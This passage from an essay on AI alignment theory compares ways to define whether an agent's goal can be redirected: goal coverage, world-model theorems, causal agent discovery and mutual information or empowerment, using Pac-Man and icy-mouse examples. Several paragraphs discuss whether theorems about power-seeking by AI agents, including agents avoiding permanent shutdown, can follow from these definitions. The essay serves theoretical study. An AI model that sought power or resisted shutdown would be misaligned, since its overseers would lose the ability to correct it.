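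On a similar scale for Pac-Man, a player who reaches a given goal with probability p scores (p − 1/3)/(2/3). The maximizer scores 1 on every goal, and the random chooser scores 0. The apple-eater scores 1 when the goal is the apple and −1/2 when it is the ghost or the cherry. His average is 0, the same as the random chooser's, so only the separate scores show that he always reaches the apple.

### Competence and world models

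*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) compares an agent with the best possible policy for each goal, because some goals are hard for every agent. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal in the class, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times the highest achievable probability. The player described earlier always heads for the best outcome but reaches the cherry on only 90 per cent of his attempts and the apple on 30 per cent. If no player could do better in that maze, his failure rate at reaching each fruit is zero, although he is not retargetable from death to fruit.

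Richens and colleagues consider goals that can have many steps, such as reaching one place and then another, and can include alternatives. They prove that an agent with a bounded failure rate on such goals must have learned a model of its environment, in the sense that one can work out the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone.

Suppose that pressing a button opens a door with unknown probability P. One can ask the agent to press the button 100 times and have the door open either at most k times or more than k times, and require it to commit to one alternative with its first action. A competent agent commits to the likelier one, so its choice switches when k is near 100P. One can therefore estimate P by varying k and finding where the choice switches.

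For goals with up to n steps, where n is more than 1, the error in the estimate of P is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With P = 1/2 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.11 for n = 51 and 0.03 for n = 501. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided δ is below 1/2, and to agents that can't observe everything.

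Planners need a world model, so this result brings coverage closer to Wentworth's internal search than the permutation definition is. But as Richens and colleagues point out, the theorem does not show that the agent uses the model to plan. An enormous look-up table that listed the right action for every goal and every history would also meet the theorem's conditions. They also prove that if the agent only has to achieve goals with its first action, even optimal behaviour reveals nothing about the probabilities.

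Coverage alone is also not enough to prove a theorem about power-seeking. The dial with five ghost positions covers both death and survival, but most of its settings lead to death. Counting works again if Θ contains exactly one setting for each outcome and the procedure always produces the outcome its setting specifies. In the example with 1,001 final screens, 1,000 of which require survival, the player then survives at 1,000 of the 1,001 settings. This argument needs no permutations, but its result depends entirely on which goals Θ includes. The world-model theorem does not help here because it assumes that the agent can get from every state to every other state, which is false if shutdown is permanent.

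The effort needed to check coverage varies enormously. For a linear system, whose state changes at the rate Ax + Bu for a state x with n components and an input u, it is enough to check whether the matrix [B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] has rank n. For a trained agent, someone has to try the goals, and Cifuentes notes that the number of goals in Richens and colleagues' class grows doubly exponentially with the number of steps. The proofs use far fewer goals, and Richens and colleagues' argument uses only n composite goals. If nobody knows which setting should produce a target, failing to find one does not prove that none exists.

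Coverage has a practical advantage for language models because it does not require permuting a prompt. *GenCtrl* (2026) presents an algorithm that estimates which outputs a user can steer a generative model to in a dialogue. Its error bounds depend on the number of samples and require only that the model's outputs be bounded. In tests on language models and image generators, controllability was fragile and depended heavily on the experimental setting.

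### Changing the world instead of the goal

Another approach is to keep the goal fixed and change what the system's actions do. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent, roughly, as a system that would choose a different policy if its actions had different effects. They also considered Flint's idea of redirecting an optimizing system, but were unclear how to use it to locate the agent, because changing almost any part of such a system changes where it ends up.

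Their main example is a mouse in the middle square of a row of three. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intends with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. If it tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. Suppose the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way three times out of four. A mouse that has learned this will try to go left, which again gives it a 0.7 chance of getting the cheese. It still wants cheese, but its policy has changed because its movements now have different effects.

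The test can also distinguish an agent's goals from the means it uses to reach them. If the experimenters make the cheese independent of the mouse's position, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, which shows that its position mattered to it only as a way of getting cheese.

To apply the test to Pac-Man, suppose the player has three buttons, one for each outcome, and someone swaps the wiring of the ghost and cherry buttons. A maximizer who knows about the swap and wants the cherry presses the other button. The random chooser does not respond to the swap, and neither does a dial that always presses the same button at a given position. The apple-eater is an agent if he finds out which button leads to the apple and presses it, but not if he just presses the third button. Even when he is an agent, he has no target that anyone could change. The definition therefore covers whether a system pursues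 a goal, but not whether someone else can choose that goal.

The test distinguishes some searches from look-up tables. A table that lists one button for each utility function keeps giving the old button after the swap. But there are only six ways to wire three buttons to three outcomes, so a table with 36 rows, one for each combination of wiring and utility function, would give the right button after any swap. A system can therefore pass the test without searching if someone has prepared it for every change the experimenters make.

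Kenton and colleagues distinguish agents from their makers much as Turner and Tadepalli do. A thermostat does not adapt if its heater starts to cool the room, so it is not an agent by itself. Its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would do this, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Likewise, a reinforcement learning policy that no longer changes after training is generally not an agent, but the training process is.

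This definition yields no theorem about power-seeking either, because a player who tracks down the ghost wherever it goes is as much an agent as one who avoids it. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, their procedure correctly identifies which variables are decisions and which are the utilities they serve. The procedure therefore provides evidence about what a particular system pursues, which a count over permuted settings can't provide.

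Gathering the evidence takes many comparisons. For each pair of variables, the procedure holds all the others fixed at each combination of values in turn and checks whether changing one variable affects the other. The mouse example has three ordinary variables (the mouse's choice, its position and the cheese) and three more that describe how these are determined. If each of the six had only two possible values, this could take up to 6 × 5 × 2⁴ = 480 comparisons. Kenton and colleagues say that more efficient methods exist but usually require further assumptions.

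The system must also be able to learn of each change, and the proof assumes that it always responds by maximizing expected utility. Even then, the result depends on which variables the experimenters include in the model. Kenton and colleagues show this with an *actor-critic* system, in which one component chooses actions using another component's predictions of their reward. The system counts as two agents if the model includes these predictions, but as one in a coarser model that omits them.

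### Information between setting and outcome

The remaining approach measures how much information the setting provides about the outcome. It builds on *Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005), which proposes a general measure of how much control an animal or robot has over its surroundings. The paper defines *empowerment* as the most information that an agent's next n actions can carry about what its sensors will register afterwards. Empowerment is zero if the agent's actions don't affect what it senses.

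The underlying quantity is *mutual information*. If X is the outcome and we draw the setting θ at random, it equals

I(θ; X) = H(X) − H(X | θ),

where H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x) measures, in bits, how uncertain the outcome is before we know the setting, and H(X | θ) measures the average uncertainty that remains once we know it. In the channel that Klyubin and colleagues measure, the input is a sequence of actions, not a goal or a utility function. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* comes closer, since it uses mutual information to measure how precisely a controller's setting determines a system's final state.

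Suppose we draw one of the six versions of the utilities 10, 5 and 0, with equal probability. The maximizer ends up with each outcome a third of the time, so H(X) is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Knowing the utilities removes all the uncertainty, so the information is also 1.58 bits. For the random chooser the information is zero, because knowing his utilities doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the outcome. It is also zero for the apple-eater, because his outcome is certain even without knowing his utilities.

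For the numerical chooser, which gives the ghost at 1 and fruit at 2 to 6, the information is

−(1/6) log₂ (1/6) − (5/6) log₂ (5/6) ≈ 0.65 bits,

if we count the fruit as one outcome. The reversed dial, with fruit at 1 and the ghost elsewhere, gives exactly the same sum.

These figures depend on how often we use each setting. Empowerment avoids this dependence by using the *capacity*, the largest mutual information that any distribution over the inputs can produce. Someone who used position 1 half the time would get one bit from either dial.

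| Procedure | Outcomes covered | Adapts to rewired buttons | Bits, settings equally likely | Capacity in bits | Retargetable from death to fruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always eats the apple | 1 | only if he tracks the apple | 0 | 0 | for every n |
| Random chooser | 0 | no | 0 | 0 | for every n |
| Ghost at 1, fruit at 2–6 | 2 | no | 0.65 | 1 | 5-fold |
| Fruit at 1, ghost at 2–6 | 2 | no | 0.65 | 1 | no |
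| Maximizer that searches | 3 | yes | 1.58 | 1.58 | 2-fold |
| Small table of its choices | 3 | no | 1.58 | 1.58 | 2-fold |

Information falls as control is lost, which the permutation definition does not capture. When the Boltzmann player's temperature rises from 1 to 20, the information falls from about 1.53 bits to 0.03, even though the player becomes more retargetable in the permutation sense. Information also depends on the range of targets. The 100-position dial that gives the ghost at one position and the cherry at the other 99 carries 0.08 bits, while the dial with a different outcome at each position carries 6.64.

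Capacity and coverage agree in the extreme case. Capacity reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of outcomes, exactly when every outcome has a setting that produces it with certainty. *Generalized Measures of Information Transfer* (2011) proves a similar result for controllers that act without observing the initial state. But capacity does not measure whether a procedure follows instructions. The player who minimizes utility has a capacity of 1.58 bits, the same as the player who maximizes it.

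It also doesn't detect search, since the maximizer and the table have the same decision function. And it can't support a theorem about which outcomes a procedure tends towards, because swapping the names of the ghost and the fruit turns the numerical chooser into the reversed dial, which favours the opposite set, without changing the information.

Empowerment in its original form is much closer to a measure of power than of redirectability. A player at a junction with a fruit on either side has one bit of empowerment, and a dead player has none. A player who could reach 99 final states, each of which looks different to him, would have about 6.63 bits. Klyubin and colleagues proposed that organisms might use empowerment as a utility function, and compared it to the advantage of having more available moves in the board game Othello. An agent with that utility function would seek options by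 design. The theorems about power-seeking concern whether agents with other goals would do so too.

Computing the information requires the outcome probabilities at every setting. A standard algorithm by Blahut then finds the capacity when there are finitely many settings and outcomes. For a training process, those probabilities have to be estimated from repeated runs, and a small number of runs makes a procedure look more controllable than it is. With 24 reward functions, four final states and 50 runs per reward function, a process that ignored its reward and reached each state equally often would still appear to carry about 0.04 bits on average.
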